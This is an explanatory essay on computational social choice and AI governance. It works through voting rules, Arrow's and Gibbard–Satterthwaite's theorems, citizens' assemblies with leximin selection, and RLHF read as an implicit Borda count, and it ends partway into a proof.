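# Computational social choice and future demands for a collective say over AI

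## The case for preparing methods early, and the voting theory it relies on

Computational social choice is the study of algorithms that turn many people's preferences into a group decision, which can be a single choice, a ranking or a set of winners. The field grew out of social choice theory, the part of economics and philosophy that studies voting. It adds questions from computer science about how long a procedure takes to run, how much information about the voters it requires and how easily someone can manipulate it. Its researchers have held a workshop every two years since 2006. Many of their early problems came from elections, committees and public budgets. More recently, some of them have turned to artificial intelligence, where developers already collect judgements from many people and have to combine them in one system.

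Suppose a law required an AI system to reflect the values of everyone it affects. To comply, the company's engineers would need people to ask, questions those people could answer, and a rule for combining conflicting answers. They would also want some assurance that a determined faction could not manipulate the rule. Without such methods, the company could plausibly persuade the legislature that compliance is impossible.

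### Critch's argument

Andrew Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, argued that computer scientists should develop these methods before anyone demands them. Critch, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, rated ten areas of AI research by how much they might help with "existential safety", which means keeping AI from posing risks as grave as human extinction. The ratings grew out of a longer study, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), which described 29 research directions and sorted them by how many people and how many AI systems each one involves. Computational social choice falls in the category where many people share one system. Critch and Krueger discussed the possible harmful side effects of every direction but declined to say which directions mattered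 most, which Critch did in his essay five months later.

Critch starts from what he calls governance demands, which are social and political pressure for AI technology to produce or avoid some effect on society as a whole. Examples are "AI technology should be fair" and "AI technology should not lead to human extinction". Consumer demand differs because a customer who gets what she paid for has no further effect on the rest of the industry. A company that meets a governance demand also provides evidence that it can be met, and may have to break with competitors who were denying this. Critch's example is Twitter, which had recently decided to maintain a civic integrity policy. He reads the decision as a response to pressure from the company's employees and civic society.

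According to Critch, technical research can serve such demands by anticipating, legitimizing and fulfilling them. Anticipating means guessing which demands will arise over the next 10 to 30 years, and fulfilling means supplying a working method once a demand has come. The argument depends mostly on legitimizing, which Critch defines as making it easier to establish common knowledge that a demand is likely to become a legal or professional standard. (Common knowledge is what everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows.) A standard usually has to look reasonable before anyone will pass it, and it does not look reasonable if nobody can see how to meet it. So a researcher who publishes the beginnings of a solution changes what a legislature can plausibly ask for, without lobbying anyone.

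If the algorithms that would satisfy a demand are ten years of research away, large companies can easily maintain, perhaps sincerely, that the demand cannot be met and is therefore illegitimate. That position is harder to sustain if the algorithms are one year away, and harder still if they already exist. Critch says only that denial becomes "a bit harder (though still possible)".

Anyone who accepts this argument has a motive to oversell, since a researcher who wants the regulation could announce that the problem is solved so that the legislature proceeds. Critch rules this out. He wants solutions that raise confidence when researchers describe them broadly and truthfully, because exaggeration would degrade the shared sense of what legitimacy is. A legislature that mandates a method which then fails will also be slower to believe later claims of feasibility, even true ones.

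The argument's weak point is its premise that doubts about feasibility hold such demands back, since cost or indifference might do so just as well. Commenters on the essay raised other doubts. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, for example, thought the more obvious steps were to improve institutions directly and to make AI better at tasks that help guide society.

Critch scored research areas out of 10 for their helpfulness to existential safety. He gave computational social choice 7, compared with 8 for interpretability and accountability research and 6 for fairness research. Preference learning, which concerns getting one system to do what one person wants, got 1. He also scored neglect, meaning how far technical progress falls short of need, regardless of how much people discuss a subject. He scored the neglect of computational social choice at 7 out of 10 for 2015 and 5 for 2020,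 and forecast 4 for 2030. For interpretability he expected a fall from 6 to 2 between 2020 and 2030, partly because companies have commercial reasons to understand their own products. He evidently thought the gap in social choice was less likely to close. Critch calls all these figures "entirely subjective" and formed them with essentially no deference to other researchers, so they reflect one informed person's view in 2020 of where research effort should go.

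The score of 7 rests on a forecast. Critch expects that once companies can build very powerful AI systems that reliably do what an individual user wants, they will come under pressure to sell them, because sales bring in money and information, hoarding looks antisocial, and political elites will be happier if the technology spreads. He therefore expects it to spread, though he concedes that he may be wrong. Each user would then have a capable and obedient system, but society as a whole would become far harder to follow, because so many of these systems would act at once and faster than people can monitor. Only other algorithms could then hold the combined behaviour of algorithms to account. Critch calls the standard they would apply an "algorithmic social contract", a phrase from a 2018 paper by Iyad Rahwan for whatever broadly agreeable set of principles, if any, people expect algorithms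 to obey in relation to human society.

Critch grants that humanity could instead agree to slow down and give its institutions time to adjust, but he doubts that present legal norms could stably manage such an economy. He still thinks those norms are much better than the replacements that many computer scientists propose. He also does not want to leave the problem for future AI systems to solve, because people who had never worked on social choice would have no way to check whether the answers were sensible. He judged computational social choice more mature than fairness or interpretability research, but still far from ready.

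### A research programme for training

Most of this concerns a future in which a legislature or the public demands a say over AI, but companies that train language models already face a narrower version of the problem.

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text, after which it can continue a passage but is prone to repetitive or harmful output. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The developer collects several answers to the same prompt and shows them to human raters, usually two at a time, and the raters pick the better one by some criterion such as helpfulness. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on these picks to give any answer a score that predicts how raters would judge it. The language model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring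 answers more likely. Raters often disagree, and the usual method treats their disagreement as noise around one true score for each answer.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, object that this combines people's preferences opaquely, whether or not anyone chose it for that purpose. The twelve authors, who include computer scientists, philosophers and a mathematician, wrote the paper after a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023. They reach a conclusion close to Critch's from a different starting point, which is that training needs social choice methods now. They expect these methods to make the system fairer, to make feedback on questions of fact more accurate (because diverse raters are less likely to miss something important), and to make the result more widely accepted.

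The paper turns the idea into research questions. One is who should judge the outputs when a developer cannot ask everyone the system affects. Another is what exactly these people would choose between. They could in principle vote on the numerical settings of the whole neural network, but that is hopeless in practice. Voting on two answers to one prompt is manageable but gives little guidance on the next prompt. They could also vote on probability distributions over answers, so that a chatbot would not give the same reply to a contested question every time.

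Another open question is what form the feedback should take. Conitzer and colleagues set three requirements: people should find it natural to give, it should reveal something about their values, and a training method should be able to use it. Open-ended comments are natural and revealing, but the training methods of 2024 could not use them. Sorting answers alphabetically would be natural and usable but would reveal nothing about people's values. It is also unclear how to handle raters who have no settled preference, and whether deep disagreement is a reason to build separate systems for different communities. Separate systems may divide people unnecessarily and might come into conflict.

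By June 2026 this work had grown enough for a survey. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats alignment as partly a search for fair principles to accommodate people's different values. The results it covers include proofs that particular training methods violate desirable properties of a voting rule. To follow these proofs, a reader needs to know what the properties are and how far any voting rule can satisfy them.

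### One hundred voters, three answers

Suppose a chatbot is asked a question that divides the public. It could give one of three answers. Answer A argues for one side, answer B gives an overview of both, and answer C argues for the other side. A hundred people rank the answers from best to worst. Forty-five rank them A, B, C, thirty rank them C, B, A, and twenty-five rank them B, C, A.

The plurality rule elects the option that the most voters rank first. Many countries elect politicians this way. Here A wins with 45 first places, against 30 for C and 25 for B, even though the other 55 voters rank A last.

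The Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century, uses the whole ranking. With three options, each voter gives two points to her first choice, one to her second and none to her third. With *n* options, the points run from *n* − 1 down to 0. A collects 90 points, B 125 and C 85, so B wins. An option's total also equals the number of times a voter prefers it to a rival. Fifty-five voters prefer B to A and seventy prefer B to C, which adds up to 125.

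Borda's contemporary, the Marquis de Condorcet, asked which option would beat every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Such an option is called a Condorcet winner. Here it is B, which beats A by 55 to 45 and C by 70 to 30. A, the plurality winner, is the Condorcet loser, meaning that it loses to every other option head-to-head.

A fourth method, instant runoff, eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes and transfers each of those ballots to the voter's next choice. Here B has the fewest, with 25, and is eliminated first. All of B's voters prefer C to A, so C wins the final round by 55 to 45.

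| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first places) | 45 | 25 | 30 | A |
| Borda count (points) | 90 | 125 | 85 | B |
| Head-to-head contests won | 0 | 2 | 1 | B |
| Instant runoff (final round) | 45 | out | 55 | C |

The ballots are the same in every row of this table, yet each of the three answers wins under some respectable voting rule. A developer who announces that a chatbot follows "what people prefer" therefore has not said which rule defines that preference. RLHF also depends on a choice of rule, and some standard versions implicitly use the Borda rule.

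Borda and Condorcet agree in this example, but they can disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives a case with 21 voters and four candidates. One candidate beats each of the others head to head, but beats one of them by only 11 votes to 10. That rival beats a third candidate by 21 to 0, and so has more Borda points than the first, 44 to 38. The results differ because Borda's count reflects the margin of each contest, while Condorcet's criterion considers only who won. The dispute over which candidate should win is more than two hundred years old. Mathias Risse and Steven Brams defend the Condorcet winner, and Donald Saari and Michael Dummett defend the Borda winner.

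### Majorities that go in a circle

Condorcet's criterion has a further difficulty, which Condorcet himself found in 1785. Sometimes no option beats all the others. Three voters and three options are enough:

- voter 1 ranks A, then B, then C
- voter 2 ranks B, then C, then A
- voter 3 ranks C, then A, then B

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Every option loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority preference runs in a circle. Each voter's own ranking is consistent, so the inconsistency appears only when majority voting combines the rankings.

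Larger groups can also produce cycles, and then even carefully designed rules can choose different winners. Conitzer and colleagues construct an electorate of 23 in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The Borda count elects C, and instant runoff elects A. A method called ranked pairs elects B, because here it breaks the cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority (12 to 11 for A over B).

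Cycles do not occur in every electorate. In the chatbot example, the three answers lie along a line from one side of the debate to the other, and each voter likes an answer less the further it lies from her favourite. Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that majority preferences cannot cycle when every voter's ranking has this shape. Whether raters' rankings have this shape depends on the question. A chatbot's answers to a prompt can differ in accuracy, tone, length and politics at once, and then there is no reason to expect them to fall along a single line.

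### Arrow's theorem

Before 1951 the natural response to a cycle was to look for a better rule. The economist Kenneth Arrow instead wrote down what a good rule should do and asked which rules do it. In his framework there are some fixed options and a finite number of people, each with a ranking of the options in which ties may occur. A social welfare function is a procedure that takes one ranking from each person and returns a collective comparison of the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in what is now their standard form:

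- Unrestricted domain: the function gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose every strict preference becomes the group's preference, whatever the others think.
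- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's preference between two options depends only on how individuals rank those two. If two sets of ballots agree on A against B for every voter, the results must agree on A against B.

Arrow's theorem states that when there are more than two options, no social welfare function satisfies all five conditions.

Two familiar rules illustrate the conflict. Pairwise majority voting respects unanimity, has no dictator, and compares two options using only how voters rank those two. But it fails to return a ranking when the ballots produce a cycle, and an unrestricted domain must include such ballots. The Borda count always returns a ranking but violates independence. If the 45 voters who favour A in the chatbot example move C from last place to second, B's score falls from 125 to 80 while A's stays at 90. A then overtakes B, even though none of the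 hundred voters has changed her mind about those two. If a developer ranked answers this way, the order of two answers could depend on which others the model happened to generate.

The political scientist William Riker took the theorem to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Others reply that nobody should have asked for all five conditions together, which seems the more useful reading in practice. A designer must decide which condition to relax, but the theorem does not imply that the remaining rules are equally bad.

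Relaxing the demand for a full ranking offers limited help. The philosopher Allan Gibbard examined functions whose strict preferences never form a cycle but whose ties need not be consistent. Under Arrow's other conditions, every such function gives power to a group of oligarchs, each of whom can veto any strict collective preference. Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual conclusion that any rule based on rankings must give up some independence to avoid dictators, oligarchs and vetoes.

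A second way to avoid Arrow's result is to use more information than rankings contain. Arrow excluded strength of preference because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. If people could report on a common scale how much they cared, a function could weigh a strong preference against several weak ones, and his theorem would no longer apply. The reward models used in AI training produce numerical scores, but they usually learn them from pairwise picks, and a single pick does not show how strongly the rater felt.

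### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Arrow's theorem assumes that ballots show voters' true preferences, but voters may have reasons to misreport them. In the earlier plurality example with a hundred people, A wins with 45 first places, and the 30 supporters of C rank A last. If they all vote for B instead, B wins by 55 to 45, which they prefer.

A single voter can be in the same position when the count is close. Suppose 20 of C's supporters have already switched, leaving A and B tied at 45 votes each, and ties go to A. Any one of C's ten remaining supporters can then elect B by voting for B instead of C.

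A rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever get a result she prefers by submitting a false ranking. Some rules pass this test trivially. In lecture slides on the subject the computer scientist Nisarg Shah names two: a dictatorship, which always elects one particular voter's favourite, and a constant rule, which elects the same option whatever anyone says. Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved independently that little else remains. Their theorem concerns social choice functions, which take a ranking from every voter, may receive any combination of rankings, and return exactly one winner. In Shah's statement, with at least three options no deterministic social choice function can have all of these properties at once:

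- it is strategyproof
- it is onto, meaning that every option wins under some set of ballots
- it is non-dictatorial, meaning that no voter's favourite always wins

Endriss (2019), in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, notes that the second condition can be weakened to require only that at least three different options can win. A designer therefore cannot escape the theorem by adding options that no ballots could elect, or by striking one option from a long list while the rest can still win. The theorem does not cover votes where only two options can win. A majority vote between two options fixed in advance is strategyproof and has no dictator, because a voter gains nothing by voting for the one she likes less.

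The theorem also depends on the rule being deterministic. If a rule instead draws one ballot at random and elects that voter's favourite, nobody can gain by lying, because a ballot counts only when it is drawn, and an honest ballot then elects the voter's favourite. The drawback is that an answer with 2 per cent support wins 2 per cent of the time. Strategyproof rules are also possible when preferences are restricted. If each rater wants the group's rating of an answer to be as close as possible to her own, taking the median of the ratings is strategyproof, but taking the average is not.

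The theorem establishes that an opportunity to manipulate exists under some set of ballots. It does not establish how often such opportunities arise or whether anyone could spot one. Voters who know little about the other ballots, or about the rule, may have weaker incentives to misreport their preferences. Conitzer and colleagues warn against relying on that ignorance, much as engineers avoid relying on a secret design to keep a computer secure.

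### Where a voting rule could enter training

In a simple version of RLHF, one rater ranks the candidate answers to a given prompt, and the reward model learns from that ranking. Conitzer and colleagues propose replacing the rater with a jury. Each juror ranks the answers, an explicit social welfare function merges the rankings, and the reward model learns from the result. They call this reinforcement learning from collective human feedback. The developer has to specify the function and can publish it, so that critics can ask which of Arrow's conditions it violates. The method takes more labour, since every prompt needs several raters instead of one.

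A second proposal saves some of that labour by training a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer. The developer runs the model on a large sample of profiles that matches the population the system affects, combines the predicted ratings by a stated formula, and uses the result as the reward.

The most radical version skips the final stage of training. When a user asks a question, the system generates many candidate answers, predicts how a representative set of people would judge each one, and returns the answer that wins the simulated vote.

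Conitzer and colleagues offer these as sketches in a position paper. They acknowledge that, in the two that use prediction, the model can plausibly stand in for a person only if that person, the prompt and the answers resemble those it learned from. This condition is most likely to fail for groups that seldom appear among the raters.

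## Choosing who takes part

No voting rule specifies who gets a ballot. In the chatbot example, answer B was the Condorcet winner among the hundred voters. Suppose the developer had decided that the thirty people who ranked C first had no claim to a say. Among the remaining seventy, A beats both B and C by 45 to 25. A is now the Condorcet winner, although the rule is the same and none of the excluded people ranked B first.

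### Three decisions that come before the vote

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argued that this problem undermines a popular way of thinking about AI ethics. Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, was responding to proposals that designers should not pick an ethical view for an AI system but should have it act on the combined views of society. The most ambitious of these is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004), in which a superintelligent system works out what people would want if they were as intelligent as it is. Baum's objection is that society has no single combined view. Designers will get different ones depending on three decisions:

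- standing: whose views count
- measurement: how the designers find out what those views are
- aggregation: how they combine them

Baum argues that designers have to make these decisions at the start and cannot "let the AI figure it out". A collective process can reconsider who belongs to it, but how it does so depends on its initial setup. For example, women in the United States first got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

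His running example for standing is the self-driving car. Driving fast saves the occupants time, but driving slowly saves energy, which is better for almost everyone else. One study he cites found that energy efficiency per mile varied by 13 per cent depending on the car's programming. If the car learns its driving style from its occupants, its designers have denied standing to everyone else, perhaps without noticing that they made a decision.

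Most proposals give standing to humanity, or to some unspecified part of it. About a quarter of living people are under 15, and elections usually exclude them. Future generations could vastly outnumber the present one. Farm animals have a stake in the robots that may one day manage them. If AI systems ever merited standing, someone could copy them until they outvoted everyone else.

Measurement is less discussed in politics but can matter as much. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future. Their discount rates range from −6 per cent, at which future gains are worth more than present ones, to infinity, at which future gains are worth nothing. He attributes much of the spread to the researchers' methods. He also imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A questionnaire would show that she wants cars to save energy, while a log of her driving would show the opposite,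 and either could be taken as her real view.

He raises a problem with trying to avoid Condorcet's cycles by weighing how strongly people feel. Some people hold values they refuse to trade against anything. If one person thinks nobody may pollute beyond a certain level and another thinks nobody may restrict how people drive, a system that measures strength of feeling could end up with two opposing views that are both infinitely strong.

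An algorithm can do very little to settle who has standing, because an algorithm that selects the electorate needs a criterion, and somebody has to choose it. It can show how much depends on that choice. A developer who has ballots from a disputed group can count the votes with and without those ballots, and if the winner is the same, the dispute matters less for that decision. Measuring people's views is partly an empirical problem. Researchers can test whether two methods agree or whether rewording a question changes the answers, but when the methods disagree, more data will not show which one captured a person's true view. Theory helps most with aggregation, where results like Arrow's narrow the designer's options, though she still has to choose among them.

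Baum therefore seems right that someone must decide these matters politically, above all who has standing. His further conclusion, that the case for social choice is weak and the case for programming in a fixed ethical view is correspondingly stronger, is less convincing. By his own account, programming in a fixed view gives standing to whoever chose it, which may be one person, and whoever chooses it must also decide how to treat future generations and AI. An imperfect first electorate can also enlarge itself later, as the male electorate did, though it has to be protected in the meantime. Baum's later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people who want to bias an AI system based on social choice could try to change the society whose values it follows, in the extreme through fertility policy or genocide.

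### Assemblies chosen by lot

For these decisions, reformers most often propose a citizens' assembly, a panel of randomly selected people who meet, hear evidence and deliberate on a policy question. Selection by lottery, known as sortition, gives everyone in a territory the same claim to take part, although someone still has to choose the territory. In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) counted more than 40 organisations running such panels in over 25 countries. They credit two Irish assemblies, both commissioned by the national legislature, with leading to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion.

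*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a People's AI Constitution Council for the United States. Several developers now train their models to follow a written set of values and rules, which some call a constitution. The council would have 100 randomly selected members, representative of the country, who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing on AI. They would choose three constitutions but not write any. Candidates could come from AI companies, research organisations, or any member of the public who collected 100,000 electronic signatures. The three would normally stand for two years, after which the next council could keep, amend or replace them.

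No law would require companies to use them. A company that wanted the federal contracts covered by the scheme would have to supply a model trained on one of the three, but it could still sell models trained on something else. Kevin Frazier expects few companies to turn down such lucrative business. He also thinks large firms and nonprofits would come to prefer models that met the federal standard, which would extend the council's influence beyond government.

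The council would get much of its information from one agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI would help to compile and vet the briefing material, analyse the candidate constitutions, and reconvene the council if advances in AI made one of them inadequate. Frazier stresses that CAISI would not make the selection. Still, an agency that both briefs the council and assesses the constitutions has considerable influence over the result, and CAISI is part of the government whose purchases the council is supposed to constrain. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, reports that the government's AI testing centre, apparently the same body, has been renamed twice but remains inside the Commerce Department. The council would also consist only of Americans, while people all over the world use the models.

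The Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore wants a global constituency. In the essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), she and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang note that the heads of several AI companies have called for slower development but cannot simply agree to slow down. They compare this to a stag hunt, a game in which the hunters eat well if they all wait for the stag, but if one runs after a hare, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Every hunter would rather have the stag, and chases a hare only if he doubts that the others will wait. Landemore and Tang think the companies, and the American and Chinese governments, are in the same position.

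Players in a stag hunt will cooperate without enforcement if they are assured that the others will too. Landemore and Tang think this assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Outside evaluators could do some of the verifying, but a rival government will not be reassured by evaluators whom a company hires and who apply thresholds the company has set. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of companies and governments. It would address the pace of frontier AI, and its influence would rest on assurance rather than coercion. The proposal depends on the situation being a stag hunt. A government that prefers a lasting lead to a shared slowdown has a reason to defect even when it trusts the others completely, and a credible witness would not change its mind.

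The previous month, Landemore's essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* had set out a longer process for a different task, writing a global constitution for AI. She had already made the case for sortition with Sorota and Tang in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). Landemore would still prefer in-person assemblies in as many countries as possible, but she fears there may be no time. Her plan therefore begins with a consultation through the large chatbots, which could produce a draft within months. People would then test and enrich the draft in an online deliberation. National and local assemblies would follow, and finally a global assembly, preferably convened by the United Nations, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts.

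Landemore compares the resulting document to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners could invoke it, and those who ignored it would damage their reputations. She also expects that countries or companies that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or to favourable supplies of chips. The first stage would involve people who already use chatbots, and she accepts that this would limit its legitimacy. She argues that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them without declaring them void.

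The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to put community assemblies and global citizen deliberation at the centre of international AI governance. The organisation Connected by Data runs it as interim secretariat, and its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly. *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) described such an assembly as under construction, with climate as its first subject. In July 2026 the campaign published recommendations for the next UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and in September it held workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. Its stated goals are to inform decisions about AI and to make deliberation part of how governments reach them, and do not include a power to bind governments or companies.

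An assembly takes months to convene, which makes it too slow for some decisions. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay from August 2026, recommends two tasks that avoid this problem. An assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and it could review afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately. On this view, an assembly concerned with the pace of AI would do better to set the conditions for a slowdown beforehand than to rule on each new model.

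### Why a plain lottery is not enough

Frazier's council and Landemore's assembly are both supposed to be representative. A simple lottery would achieve this only if everyone it selected agreed to serve. Organisers write to thousands of randomly chosen people, and typically 2 to 5 per cent respond. Some groups, such as graduates, are usually overrepresented in this pool of volunteers, so organisers set quotas. A panel of 40, for instance, might have to include between 19 and 21 women, with similar limits for age, education and other characteristics relevant to the topic.

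When volunteers don't mirror the population, quotas correct the panel by giving people unequal chances of selection. Suppose that half the adults in a town have degrees, but eight of the ten volunteers do. If a four-seat panel reserves two seats for graduates and two for non-graduates, each graduate has on average a one in four chance of selection, while both non-graduates are certain to serve. No algorithm that meets the quotas can avoid this, because the average chance in each group is its number of seats divided by its number of volunteers.

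With several overlapping quotas, the algorithm does have a choice. Take a smaller panel of two, which must contain one woman and one man, and also one graduate and one non-graduate. There are six volunteers:

- Ana, Beth and Cara are women with degrees
- Dan is a man with a degree
- Eve is a woman without a degree
- Fred is a man without a degree

Only four panels meet the quotas: Ana and Fred, Beth and Fred, Cara and Fred, or Dan and Eve.

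One natural method is to fill the scarcest category first, by tossing a coin between the two non-graduates, Eve and Fred. If Eve is chosen, Dan has to join her. If Fred is chosen, one of the three women with degrees is picked at random to join him. Ana, Beth and Cara therefore each have a one in six chance of being selected, while Dan, Eve and Fred each have a one in two chance.

Flanigan and colleagues instead look at whole panels and choose a lottery over them. If each of the four panels is equally likely to be drawn, everyone has a 25 per cent chance of being selected except Fred, who has 75 per cent. This raises the lowest chance from 17 to 25 per cent. It cannot go higher, because every valid panel contains exactly one of the four graduates, so their chances add up to 100 per cent and at least one of them gets 25 per cent or less. Fred does better than under the coin toss, even though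 the method is meant to promote equality, because it first makes the lowest chance as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on, an objective known as leximin.

A real pool allows far too many panels for a computer to list. Flanigan and colleagues' algorithm starts with a few and adds others only when they improve fairness. In the example, it might start with two panels, Ana with Fred and Dan with Eve. No lottery over those two gives Beth or Cara any chance. The algorithm would then find the valid panel that most improves fairness, Beth with Fred, add it, and recalculate the best lottery. Next it would add Cara with Fred. It stops when the most helpful panel is one it already has. Flanigan and colleagues prove that the final lottery is as fair as any lottery over all possible panels. They also show that a small collection of panels is always enough, because the measure of fairness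 depends only on each volunteer's chance of being chosen, not on who sits with whom.

### Results on real assemblies

Flanigan and colleagues tested leximin on data from ten assemblies that six organisations had run in Europe and North America. They compared it with the method that the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation, had used before. The older method picks people one at a time and tries to avoid choices that would make the quotas impossible to meet later. The table shows four of the ten assemblies. Its figures for the older method are upper bounds, which the researchers estimated by running that method thousands of times.

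| Organiser | Volunteers | Seats | Average chance | Lowest chance, older method | Lowest chance, leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation (largest pool) | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | 0.03% | 2.6% |
| Healthy Democracy | 239 | 30 | 12.6% | 0.09% | 5.1% |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | 2.24% | 32.5% |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | 14.9% | 20.0% |

In nine of the ten assemblies, the older method gave some volunteers almost no chance of being selected. The exception was the MASS LBP panel, whose quotas ruled out few possible panels and so did little to distort volunteers' chances. In the median assembly, 46 per cent of the pool had a lower chance under the older method than anyone had under leximin.

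The volunteers whom the older method neglected tended to combine several characteristics that were common in the pool. Even if such people volunteer more readily, this cannot make up for their low chance of selection. In the median assembly, the least likely volunteer had less than a hundredth of the average chance. To compensate, such people would have to accept invitations more than a hundred times as often as the average citizen, which is impossible when the average acceptance rate is at least 2 per cent.

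Leximin equalises the chances of selection only among people who volunteer. The great majority, who ignore the invitation letter, have no chance. Quotas compensate for their absence only as far as the volunteers in each category resemble the non-volunteers. An assembly on AI could have the right number of older non-graduates and still consist largely of people who are unusually interested in the subject.

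People may also doubt that a lottery was fair if a computer ran it in a way they cannot follow. For an assembly in Michigan, Flanigan and colleagues converted the leximin lottery into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, and the organisers drew the three digits live from lottery machines. Each volunteer could see beforehand how many of the 1,000 panels included them. In the example with six volunteers, each of the four panels would appear 250 times. The chances do not always divide evenly into thousandths, but in Michigan rounding them did not meaningfully reduce fairness. As of 2021, the researchers had not proved that this would hold in general.

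Quotas also give volunteers a reason to lie when organisers rely on self-reported information. In the town with ten volunteers, a graduate who claims to have no degree becomes one of three apparent non-graduates competing for two seats. If the three have equal chances, her chance of selection rises from 25 to 67 per cent, while the two real non-graduates are no longer certain of a place. The panel may then have three graduates while appearing to meet its quotas. The incentive to lie grows as the pool becomes less balanced. Organisers can check a degree or an address, but it would be much harder to check whether someone distrusts AI if there were a quota for that.

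### The people who rate chatbot answers

The raters who supply human feedback for training also take part in a collective decision, but companies recruit them very differently. Developers often leave the aggregation of these judgements implicit, as Kevin Baum and Slavkovik also note in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. Developers can also leave implicit who has standing, since whoever supplies the data has it. Seth Baum gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the Twitter users who talked to it. In effect, Microsoft gave standing to anyone who talked to Tay, and those users soon taught it to be obscene.

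Hiring raters avoids that outcome, but it does not produce a cross-section of the public. OpenAI described its raters in unusual detail for InstructGPT, a 2022 model that it trained in much the same way as the first ChatGPT. It hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling firm Scale AI, most of them English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI screened applicants partly by how closely their rankings of sample answers matched those of its own researchers. Even after this screening, the raters agreed with one another on only about 73 per cent of comparisons. The company acknowledged that the group did not represent everyone who would use the model or be affected by it. InstructGPT is one early model, and recruitment may have changed a good deal since.

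Screening raters for agreement with the researchers makes sense when a question has a right answer and the company wants careful workers. On a contested question, it has the opposite effect to a quota, because it removes people whose judgements differ. A company could set quotas for its raters, much as the organisers of an assembly do. It would then have to decide whether the raters should resemble its customers, the citizens of one country, or everyone the model affects.

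## How training on human feedback already works as a voting rule

Whoever the raters are, the developer has to combine their picks into one score for each answer. Treating their disagreement as noise is reasonable when they are checking whether a sum is correct. But when they disagree because their values differ, combining their picks amounts to holding an election, and we can identify exactly which voting rule it uses.

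### From picks to scores

The calculation usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer *y* a score r(*y*) and assumes that a rater prefers *y* to *z* with probability

P(*y* over *z*) = σ(r(*y*) − r(*z*)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at t = 0. Two answers with equal scores are therefore equally likely to be picked, while an answer that leads by 1 is picked 73 per cent of the time and one that leads by 3 is picked 95 per cent of the time. These probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change them.

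To find the scores, the developer minimises a loss, which is a sum over all the recorded picks:

Loss = Σ log(1 + e^(−(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer)))).

A pick adds almost nothing to the loss if the preferred answer already has a much higher score than the rejected one. If the rejected answer has the higher score, the pick adds more to the loss the larger the gap between the two scores. The scores that minimize the loss are the ones that make the observed picks most likely.

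Suppose a hundred raters compare answers A and B, and 60 of them prefer A. The loss is smallest when σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.6, which puts r(A) about 0.41 above r(B). With only two answers, the method picks the same winner as a majority vote.

If we now add a third answer, C, which is a slightly worse copy of B, sixty raters rank the answers A, B, C and forty rank them B, C, A. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, but no set of scores can now match the raters' choices on all three pairs. If A scores above B, and B scores so far above C that everyone prefers B, then everyone should also prefer A to C, but only 60 per cent do. The compromise with the smallest loss gives A a score of 0, B a score of 0.31 and C a score of −1.24.

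| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

B now has the highest score, although 60 of the 100 raters still prefer A to B. Every prediction in the table is wrong, but the average win rates are right, at 60 per cent for A, 70 per cent for B and 20 per cent for C in both columns.

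### Why the scores follow the Borda count

The averages always match in this way, so the scores rank answers by their Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, so that the developer knows the share p(*y*, *z*) of raters who prefer *y* to *z*. It also assumes that raters compare every pair equally often and that each answer can have any score.

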